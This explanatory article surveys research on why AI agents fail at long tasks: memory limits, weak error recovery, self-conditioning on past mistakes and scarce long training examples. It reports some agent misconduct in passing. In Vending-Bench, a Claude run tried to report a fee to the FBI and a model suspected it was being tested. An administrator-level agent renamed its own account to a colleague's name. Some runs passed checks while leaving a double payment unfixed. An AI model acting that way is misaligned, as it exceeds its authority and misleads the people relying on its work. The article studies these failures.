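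Developers can also train the model to write and use summaries better. In reinforcement learning, the model works on a task too long for one window, summarises its progress whenever the window is nearly full, continues from the summary and receives a reward based on the final result. If a summary leaves out the tax rule, the invoices come out wrong and the attempt gets no reward. Over many attempts, this should favour summaries that keep what later steps need. Credit assignment is still a problem, though, when an attempt contains several summaries.

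In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it described as its first trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI reported that the model had worked on a task for more than 24 hours in internal tests. This is the company's account of its own product, and how long an agent works doesn't show how often it succeeds. Wan and colleagues instead trained a separate small model, Context-12B, to manage the context for a larger one.

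### Evidence from Vending-Bench

If agents fail because their memory is full, they should do well until it fills up. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs looked for this pattern in Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash. Each task is easy to do once. The model sees the last 30,000 tokens of its history and can store anything else in a notepad or a database. They ran each model five times.

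Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. But the model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model, on average, stopped making sales before the end of its run.

Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, though they might come later in the day, so its attempt to restock failed. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents turned to unrelated actions. One Claude run declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

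These mistakes don't look like forgetting, since the delivery email was recent. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history and found that the agents with more memory did worse. For each model, they then compared the average day its memory filled up with the average day it stopped selling.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
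| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing input could not by itself explain the breakdowns. But the correlation rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst scores are identical, which would happen if only one of its runs counted. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, as one would expect if they were losing old information they needed.

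Their argument is stronger against the idea that models use long inputs badly than against the idea that the agents lacked information that had dropped out of their input. The input never exceeded 30,000 tokens, although all of these models could accept at least 100,000, and several kept making sales for weeks after it had stopped growing. The best evidence against the second idea is the experiment with different memory sizes, but it used only one small model and five runs per setting. The logs, which show agents misreading their situation and then failing to recover, are probably stronger evidence than either statistic.

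Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent runs the business for a full simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The new version adds suppliers who cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol was second at $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

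Newer models don't always do better on Vending-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, attributed the second drop to Anthropic having removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). According to Andon Labs, the model placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, suspected that it was being tested and remembered details of the original Vending-Bench paper. These are the test makers' interpretations, not controlled comparisons, but none involves a model running out of memory.

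### The claim that models do not learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, both argued in 2025 that models have a larger memory problem, which no harness had solved. A new employee who breaks the invoices once is unlikely to do it again. After six months she is far more useful than in her first week because she knows how the company works, and most of that knowledge never had to be written down for her. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed after release. The model therefore starts each session with the same abilities, plus any notes the harness gives it, however long a company has used it.

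The argument is strongest for skills. Patel compared the models' situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never played. Nobody would learn that way, however good the advice. Notes and compaction preserve facts, such as the tax rule, much better than they preserve a feel for how the shop's code fits together. That feel could make a large difference, judging by how much faster Kwa and colleagues' maintainers were than the outside contractors, although some of the gap may come from ability rather than time on the project.

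Agents also lose simple facts between sessions. Andon Labs runs a real shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna, built on Claude models. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened in April 2026 and then lost track of it, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna did nothing for months. When staff told it to search its memory for existing policies, Luna recommended letting the employee go. The policy had been in storage, but nothing had prompted Luna to look for it.

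The main reply is that a lack of on-the-job learning can't explain why agents lagged on the self-contained tasks METR measured, even eight-hour ones, because the people METR timed were newcomers too. Time horizons also rose from minutes to many hours even though models' weights stayed fixed between releases. The lack of on-the-job learning may still help explain why agents do worse in real workplaces than their benchmark scores suggest.

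Models also learn from what they read during a session. In its best Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its daily sales, worked out that it sold more at weekends and adjusted its planning, while the human player never noticed that some days were better than others. If compaction and notes let a session last for weeks, a model could do a good deal of ordinary learning within it. Developers can also train the next model on what went wrong with the last. Petersson recalls that Andon Labs' real vending machines struggled at first and became workable about six months later, presumably thanks to newer models and better harnesses. Every customer gets such improvements at once, but they come slowly and wouldn't include one shop's tax rule.

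Researchers dispute whether agents can learn from experience, and some have started to test this directly. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending businesses of different sizes, tracks how performance changes over time. Its related work section covers tests of whether agents turn their experience into reusable skills.

Experience helps only if the agent draws the right lesson from it. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, and Petersson says the team asked the GPT model in charge to justify the opening hours. The agent went through the sales records, found no sales outside those hours and concluded that the hours were ideal, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

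## Failure to notice and correct mistakes

On this explanation, agents failed at long tasks mainly because they didn't correct their mistakes. People also make mistakes throughout a long job. A programmer doing the library upgrade might put the wrong time on the invoices, but she would probably see the error on a test invoice, work out the cause and fix it. Kwa and colleagues often found GPT-4 repeating an action that had already failed, which fits this explanation. Ord likewise took the shape of METR's success curves as a sign that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

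A small change to the p^n formula shows how much repair could matter. Let p be the chance that a step is right the first time, and r the chance that the agent repairs a wrong step before it does harm. The rate of unrepaired errors is then (1 − p)(1 − r) per step, and the chance of completing n steps is

p(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

For the 100-step upgrade at p = 0.99, this gives a success rate of 37% if the agent repairs no errors, 61% if it repairs half, and about 90% if it repairs nine in ten. The task length the agent can complete at a given success rate grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r), so repairing one error in five increases that length by only a quarter.

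To repair an error, an agent has to notice it and then fix it, so r is the product of two chances. An agent that notices 90% of its errors and fixes 90% of those it notices repairs 81%, and completes the upgrade 83% of the time. Checking can also do harm, because an agent may "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils a share c of its correct steps, the error rate per step becomes

(1 − p)(1 − r) + p × c

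With p = 0.99, r = 0.9 and c = 1%, the agent completes the upgrade only 33% of the time, less often than it would without checking. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones 99 to one, so checking helps only if it spoils fewer than about one correct step in 110.

### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In 2023 several groups reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model a question, asked it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again with its criticism included. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model only revised wrong answers. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that help, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of questions answered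 correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

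Unaided review lowered every score, and it also lowered the scores of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse, so c in the formula was too high relative to r. Using the correct answers to decide when to stop sets c to zero, which explains much of the improvement in the last column. Telling a model that its multiple-choice answer is wrong also removes one of the options, so part of the gain comes from guessing again with fewer options.

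Other forms of review did no better. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers to the mathematics problems scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. An earlier study had reported large gains from review on a writing task with fixed requirements, but its first prompt had left out some of the instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after review.

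Huang and colleagues ask why a model that could correct its answer would not give the correct answer in the first place. This objection applies less to agents, because they learn things during a task that they did not know when they acted. If an agent breaks the date conversion at step 30 and a test fails at step 86, the failed test gives it new information, whereas a model rereading its own answer to an exam question gets none. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly found that self-correction works where reliable feedback comes from outside the model, or after large-scale fine-tuning (further training on many examples).

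In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues used a method called SCoRe to train a model to correct its own mistakes. The model attempted each problem twice with no feedback in between, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one. Without the bonus, a model can get the reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it. Before the training, the model's second attempts at mathematics problems tended to score lower than its first attempts, and afterwards they scored higher. Sinha and colleagues connect this kind of training with an older proposal to have models practise correcting their own mistakes through reinforcement learning.

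SCoRe showed that developers can train a model to review its work, though only on short problems with a checkable answer. Models still struggled with more open-ended tasks. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) describes a test in which eight leading models had to write valid scientific test questions that met a set of rules, then criticise and revise their work. Their first drafts contained about one valid question on average and often none, and revision helped only modestly. The paper contrasts this with people, who often catch a mistake while making it because they keep checking their work against the goal.

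### A running sum with the plan supplied

An agent that doesn't correct a mistake also has to continue with the mistake in its context. To test whether this makes further mistakes more likely, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no knowledge or planning, so a model can fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word and must look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right answers are 88, 57 and −7. The sequence of words determines each step, so the model has no decisions to make.

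The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and first told them to report only the total, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

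The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when the researchers asked only for lookups, or only for the sum of two numbers, so the individual operations were not the problem. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up numbers. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task needs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its last reported total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns incorrect. They considered two possible causes, the growing context and the model's conditioning on its own accumulated errors.

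To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors must be causing the further decline, because the length hasn't changed.

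With a clean history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, remained nearly perfect. But the large models also got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from models' tendency to continue patterns in the prompt, which also lets them learn a task from a few examples. A history full of wrong totals acts as a set of such examples and can lead models to produce more. Larger models continue patterns better, which may be why size did not help.

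However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns. The 15-turn figure counts a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to imitate. The simple p^n formula also treats the task as failed at that point. Self-conditioning matters for tasks where the agent can still recover, because it has to repair the first error while it is more likely to make another.

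### Why thinking models were unaffected

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, because it rewards correct results. Or the protection may come from the model's input, because the researchers deleted the reasoning of earlier turns from the history. The model therefore reasoned about each turn afresh, and in the reasoning the researchers read, it did not refer back to its earlier answers.

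The researchers also let a non-thinking model, Gemma3 12B, see only its most recent turns, and it lasted longer the fewer turns it saw. So hiding old errors helps even without reinforcement learning. Writing out reasoning is not enough by itself, because Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when given a history of worked reasoning with errors in it. When the researchers removed old reasoning from the history of models that had merely been told to think step by step, those models copied the format of their past answers and stopped reasoning, while the Qwen3 thinking models kept reasoning.

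The two explanations are hard to separate because only models trained by reinforcement learning kept reasoning after their earlier reasoning was removed from the context. Running a thinking model with all its earlier reasoning still in the context, including the mistakes, would help to distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues report no such test.

If the protection comes from reinforcement learning, it belongs to the model and should hold in any harness. If it comes from the hidden history, developers could protect any model by trimming its context, but only in tasks that don't need the old context. This would work for the running sum, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In the library upgrade, trimming would delete the tax rule, which the model still needs.

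Resisting self-conditioning is also different from self-correction, since a model that never looks at its earlier answers has not noticed that they were wrong. The results were mixed when the researchers told models to check the previous total at every turn, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better in the early turns, but the checks used up their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They reasoned at excessive length and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when recalculating.

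Thinking greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Among thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. A sum that long gives many chances for error, so these models either made very few mistakes or corrected them before answering, but the experiment does not show which.

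### From the running sum to real agents

A running-sum task could overstate or understate how much self-conditioning matters in an agent's work. It could overstate the effect because every turn is the same, which makes a pattern of wrong answers unusually easy to continue, and because the model gets no sign that a total is wrong, whereas a coding agent gets error messages and failing tests. It could understate the effect because real tasks offer many more ways to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and they present their results as observations about current models, which further training might change. They did not test people on the task, so their remark that people usually improve with practice rests on general experience.

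Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic settings. They used another group's annotated records of failed agents on three benchmarks: GAIA (research questions), ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online store). They searched the annotations for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the attempt broke down, and estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

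These percentages are weaker evidence than the experiments with edited histories. An agent may repeat a mistake because its earlier attempt is in the context or because it never had a better idea, and the record of a single run looks the same in both cases. Distinguishing the two causes requires an experiment that changes only the history.

### Errors that announce themselves

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested directly whether agents notice when something goes wrong, by breaking their tools in various ways over 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool reported an error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When a tool instead returned a wrong value in the correct format, they did so in 58.8%. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of their apparent detections of wrong values may have been false alarms.

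Suppose that an agent gets 99% of steps right the first time and fixes every error it notices. By the repair formula, it would complete the 100-step upgrade 92% of the time if it noticed 91.3% of its errors, and 66% of the time if it noticed 58.8%. Both figures would be lower if the agent also acted on false alarms and spoiled correct work.

The models trained to reason noticed fewer of the faults than their ordinary versions. They changed their plans more often but recovered no better. Asking agents to check the result after every tool call did not close the gap between loud and silent errors. Sinha and colleagues had a similar result when they asked for checks at every turn.

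*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports tests in which agents' tools failed. After failing the task, the agent received a description of the problem. Performance then improved strongly for both weaker and stronger models, by more than extra reasoning could explain. The paper concludes that agents fail mainly at diagnosis, since they can often recover once they know what the problem is.

An agent's own mistakes usually don't trigger an error message. If it enables roaming on the wrong customer's phone line, the system reports success because the command itself worked. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models handle such errors. They built 968 conversations in which an assistant uses tools, and inserted mistakes made by either the user or the assistant. Models had to diagnose the errors in somebody else's conversation in one test, and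 find and repair errors in their own earlier turns in the other. They reliably recognised the user's mistakes but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse at correcting their own conversations than at judging another.

The drop may not come entirely from a blind spot for one's own work, because repairing an error is also harder than describing one. Still, other evidence suggests that models judge a finished record more easily than they monitor a task in progress. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models reviewed records of past runs and were mistaken only 6% of the time about whether something had gone wrong. They had more difficulty finding the faulty steps and explaining the failure. They also had more trouble detecting the subtle errors in easier tasks than the conspicuous ones in harder tasks.

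### Resuming from somebody's mistake

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested the whole process from noticing an error to repairing it. Ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) attempted customer-service tasks, scripted sequences of requests and tasks in personal apps. The researchers selected 129 errors that the models had made on their own in these attempts. They saved the history and the state of the system just after each error, then let 12 models continue from that point. Each model faced each error it was tested on four times, once with no help, once with a notice that an earlier action had been wrong, once with the location of the wrong action, and once with a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

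A complete recovery required the model to correct the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task. If there was a user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The table shows the share of attempts in which a model corrected the error and the share that were complete recoveries.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
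|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Telling models that they had inherited an error, and even which action was at fault, made almost no difference for most of them. This seems to contradict *Beyond Function Calling*, but its hints described the problem in the environment, which gave the agent a diagnosis. An agent told only which earlier action was wrong still has to work out what that action changed and how to undo it, and only the repair guidance supplied that information. The errors also differed, since *Beyond Function Calling* used faulty tools and the other test used agents' own wrong actions.

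The table includes 15 errors that the researchers proved could not be undone and 57 that they found no way to undo, so its rates understate how well models recover from errors known to be fixable. The researchers had repaired the other 57 errors themselves before any model tried, and on these the models did better but still poorly. With guidance, the best model completed 54% of recoveries in the two sets of tasks that all the models attempted, and half of the models completed fewer than 10%. Twelve of these 57 errors were never corrected by any model in any run.

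Models sometimes reached a correct final result without correcting a mistake. In the tasks with personal apps, 84 attempts passed the original success test, but 40 of them left the error in place, including cases where somebody had been paid twice. In the scripted tasks, models given guidance corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

The experiment's average is a poor guide to leading models, because ten of the 12 models were open-weight, some of them small, and GPT-6.1-sol did far better than any of them. Most models also continued from a history that another model had produced, so the experiment cannot show whether agents overlook their own errors more than other agents' errors. If Liu and colleagues are right that models judge others' work more easily, an inherited error should be easier to spot. But the model saw the error as part of its own conversation,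 not as a record to criticise, and this may matter more than who made the mistake.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Many agents fail even though they have seen evidence of their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, a message or result contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses fixed the error.

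In one record from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different person. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Checking the chat's user list or the message itself would have exposed the mistake. The run failed because nothing prompted the agent to check why no answer came.

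The mistakes in the 95 runs began at a median of 18% of the way through and typically became visible only much later. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In another 56, the mistake came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

The study has two weaknesses as a measure of recovery. It includes only failed runs, so errors that agents noticed and repaired are missing. It also relied on a language model, Claude, for annotation. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's annotations with human labels for 88 of the runs, and in 37 of them Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than the step people had labeled decisive. The two don't necessarily conflict, since an early error can become decisive later, but the difference shows how much the results depend on what counts as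 the mistake.

### Training agents to recover

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured recovery from mistakes in complete runs, including successful ones. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, carried out tool-use tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra marked the mistakes and judged which ones the agent later repaired. Of the runs, 84% contained at least one mistake, and the agent repaired 19% of its mistaken steps. If r in the formula were 19%, the agent could complete tasks about 23% longer than an agent that repaired nothing.

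They then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the outcome of the task. It made fewer mistakes, but the share it repaired hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on outcomes automatically teaches recovery, although it comes from one small model and one training method.

Li and Cai's method gives the model practice at recovering from mistakes. It looks for points where attempts at the same task diverged and ended differently, or where an agent got into a loop. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent resumes from a saved state near that point. Training rewards the new attempt according to how much better it ends than the old one. The method removes the hint from the text the model learns from, so the model must learn to recover unprompted. In one run after training, an agent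 set a budget limit to 20,000, the user's figure in Chinese yuan, then noticed that the limit should be in dollars and changed it to 2,857.14.

Li and Cai's method improved recovery only slightly over ordinary reinforcement learning, raising the share of repaired steps by 2.5 percentage points and the share of runs with every mistake repaired by 2.7. The average score on the tasks rose from 39.6 before training to 41.3 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 45.4 with their method. Better recovery can explain only some of that extra gain, because the method also reduced the number of mistakes more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and part of the gain came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions.

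Other projects train agents on failures that tools report. *Failure makes the agent stronger* (2026) describes training on short sequences containing a wrong tool call, a reflection on it and a corrected call, which improved both recovery and success in longer conversations. For *Agent-Reflex* (2026), researchers logged 177,700 tool results across nine benchmarks, found that about one in seven was an error, and inserted the same kinds of error into training tasks. Such training covers errors that agents often meet in practice, but it prepares them less well for the tax rule that nobody mentions again or the command that succeeds on the wrong phone line, because neither produces an error message.

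## Too few long examples to learn from

Agents may handle long work badly because they have seen few examples of it. Language models learn mostly from published text, and people usually publish the result of their work without the steps that led to it. The finished library upgrade would be published as a list of changes to about 40 files, including the line that keeps invoices in local time. The list wouldn't show the programmer searching the release notes, learning about the tax rule or tracing a failed test. A model trained on thousands of such lists would learn what a good upgrade looks like but little about how to carry one out.

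People who build agents describe the same gap. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training data for coding agents, gives pull requests as an example. These are code changes that developers propose to a shared project. A pull request shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them, what she read before editing, or how test results led her to revise. The Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory writes in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) that public web text rarely includes records of actions, tool output, execution logs, or the results of checks.

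In *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, the METR researcher says that long practice tasks are scarce too, and that this is probably the historical cause of the lag. The researcher explains that a program can't easily score the design taste involved in an eight-hour programming job, so developers have few long tasks they can use for automatic training. Successful long examples are also expensive. If the best available agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a tenth of eight-hour tasks, developers need about two hours' worth of attempts for each successful short example and 80 hours' worth for each long one. Having human experts write the examples is expensive as well.

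Even a complete record of a long job would be cut into pieces to train most models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models pre-trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The library upgrade would fill about 37 such sequences. Its tax rule at step 12 and its invoices at step 70 are about 174,000 tokens apart, so no sequence would contain both. The team later lengthened the sequences to as much as 512,000 tokens, but its largest model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in short sequences and only about 1.9 trillion in longer ones.

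### A model reading its own output

A model works best on input that resembles its training text, and researchers call a departure from such input distribution shift. At step 70 of the library upgrade, an agent with a large enough window would have about 210,000 tokens in its context, nearly all of them its own commands and their output. The METR researcher points out that base models (models trained only to predict text), at least early ones, never practised predicting long stretches of model-written text. Even thinking models probably trained on tasks far shorter than the 16-hour runs people now want. Unlike self-conditioning, which requires an earlier mistake, distribution shift could make a model less competent even if everything in its context is correct.

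Training on a stronger agent's trajectories doesn't remove the shift entirely. In the usual method, imitation, the student model learns to predict the teacher's next action from the teacher's own record up to that step. When the student works alone and does something the teacher would not have done, it has to continue from a situation that its training never covered.

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test gives this idea limited support, because a long, error-free history made their smaller models worse, though not their largest ones. That could reflect either unfamiliar input or difficulty with long input. The METR researcher also doubts the simple version of this idea. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of failure, one would expect the hazard rate to rise during a run, not fall.

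### An experiment with recipes

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a commercial model failed at long tasks because it was trained on too few long examples. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training small models from scratch in an artificial world where they controlled every example.

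The models craft items from other items in three invented domains: alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. In one task, the model has to make a Star Elixir from a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. The Ruby Matrix requires Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution, and the Nymph Gel requires a Mithril Nugget and Sylph Thread, which the model already has. The model has to reason back from the elixir to the Nymph Gel, make the gel, and continue until it has the elixir, which takes 15 turns. The inventory also contains a few useless items. The task doesn't state the recipes, so the model must have learned them in training.

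Each model had about 100 million parameters and was trained without web text. Men and colleagues define a task's length as the fewest crafting actions needed to complete it. They tested every model on 480 tasks of each length, with eight attempts per task and at most 20 steps per attempt. The table shows the share of tasks that a model completed at least once. The 5% is a share of the examples of that length, not of the whole training mix.

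| Training examples | Short tasks (1–5 steps) | Middle tasks (6–8 steps) | Long tasks (9 steps or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
| All short and middle | 98% | over 87% | 2.7% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| All short and middle, half of long | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The model trained only on short tasks could perform single crafting steps but almost never linked six of them together until a small number of middle-length examples were added to its training. Long examples helped less at first. Men and colleagues describe a rise from 0% to 11% of long tasks completed, but the model trained with all the middle-length examples and no long ones already completed 2.7%, so the first 5% of the long examples added about nine points. Training with half of the long examples brought the rate to 79%.

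Adding 5% of the long examples roughly halved success on middle tasks, although the model still had every middle example. In each of the six mixes that contained middle examples, the success rate per attempt on middle tasks was either 42–49% or 86–88%. Every run lasted 9,000 training steps, so these percentages may partly reflect which models had finished learning by then, not just how much data of each length they had.

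Men and colleagues also trained some models on examples that contained only the actions, and others on examples that spelled out at each turn which recipe applied, what was missing and what to do next. The models trained on the more detailed examples had a per-attempt success rate nine percentage points higher on short tasks and 46 points higher on long ones. Published work mostly resembles the actions-only examples, so if the result carries over, the lack of written-out reasoning on the web matters most for long tasks.

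Replacing good training examples with poor ones sharply lowered success rates, especially on longer tasks. In one poor example, the model picks materials from its inventory without reasoning, gets nothing, and continues until it runs out of steps. With only good examples, models succeeded on 79% of attempts, averaged over the three task lengths. When half the examples were poor, the success rate was 68% on short tasks, 9% on middle tasks and 1% on long ones. When two thirds were poor, it was about 45% on short tasks and almost zero on the others. If models trained on the half-poor mix had chosen between good and poor habits once per attempt, they would have kept roughly half their successes on long tasks. They kept almost none, so the poor habits probably appeared at individual turns, as compounding errors would predict. Because the total amount of training data stayed the same, having fewer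 good examples may explain part of the loss.

Men and colleagues conclude that correct solutions alone don't teach a model to recover from mistakes. They took a model trained on a mix of good and poor examples, trained it further with a teacher, and sorted its attempts by whether each step was right. Very few successful attempts contained a wrong step. The researchers recommend that developers add examples that begin from a mistake. Li and Cai's method provides this kind of practice by resuming from points where attempts went wrong.

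### How far the crafting results carry over

The experiment shows that a model can have every component skill and still fail to combine them, and that a few examples of the combination can make a large difference. The researchers knew exactly what each model was trained on, which is impossible with a commercial model.

But the crafting world differs from real work. Its longest tasks take 20 steps, compared with 100 for the library upgrade, and every step is the same kind of action. The models had no other text to learn from, while a large commercial model has read manuals, worked solutions and forum threads in which people debug a problem over many messages. It may therefore learn to chain steps from text other than agent trajectories, so we can't use a share such as 5% to estimate how many long examples it would need.

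The experiment also can't show whether a model trained only on short tasks failed on longer ones because it couldn't plan them or because the input was unfamiliar. Its training included no history of more than five turns, so its input after the fifth turn may have looked unlike anything it was trained on. Men and colleagues also compared methods of further training, and the results depended on the length of the tasks and the quality of the earlier examples.

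### Producing the missing examples

Developers have responded by producing long examples themselves. For coding agents, they build environments, which are isolated copies of software projects where an agent can run commands and tests can check its work. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a way to build millions of such environments from real projects. Filtering left 500,000 successful trajectories totaling 30 billion tokens, an average of about 60,000 each.

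The Agents-A1 team built research tasks from a wiki. A program starts at one page and follows a chain of links, recording the passage that connects each pair of pages. A language model then writes a question whose answer is the last page in the chain, disguising the names of the pages along the chain so that a simple search won't find the answer. Strong models try to answer the question with a search engine, a page reader and a tool for running code. A checking stage accepts a task only if the answer can be verified, the question has no shortcut, and the solution consults the necessary evidence and involves real intermediate decisions. The trajectories average 45,000 tokens across all domains.

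The team used this data to train a 35-billion-parameter model, which the team reports scored 75.5 on BrowseComp. That is about twice COMPASS's score with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long trajectories, because the team also used reinforcement learning and trained the final model on the outputs of specialised teacher models.

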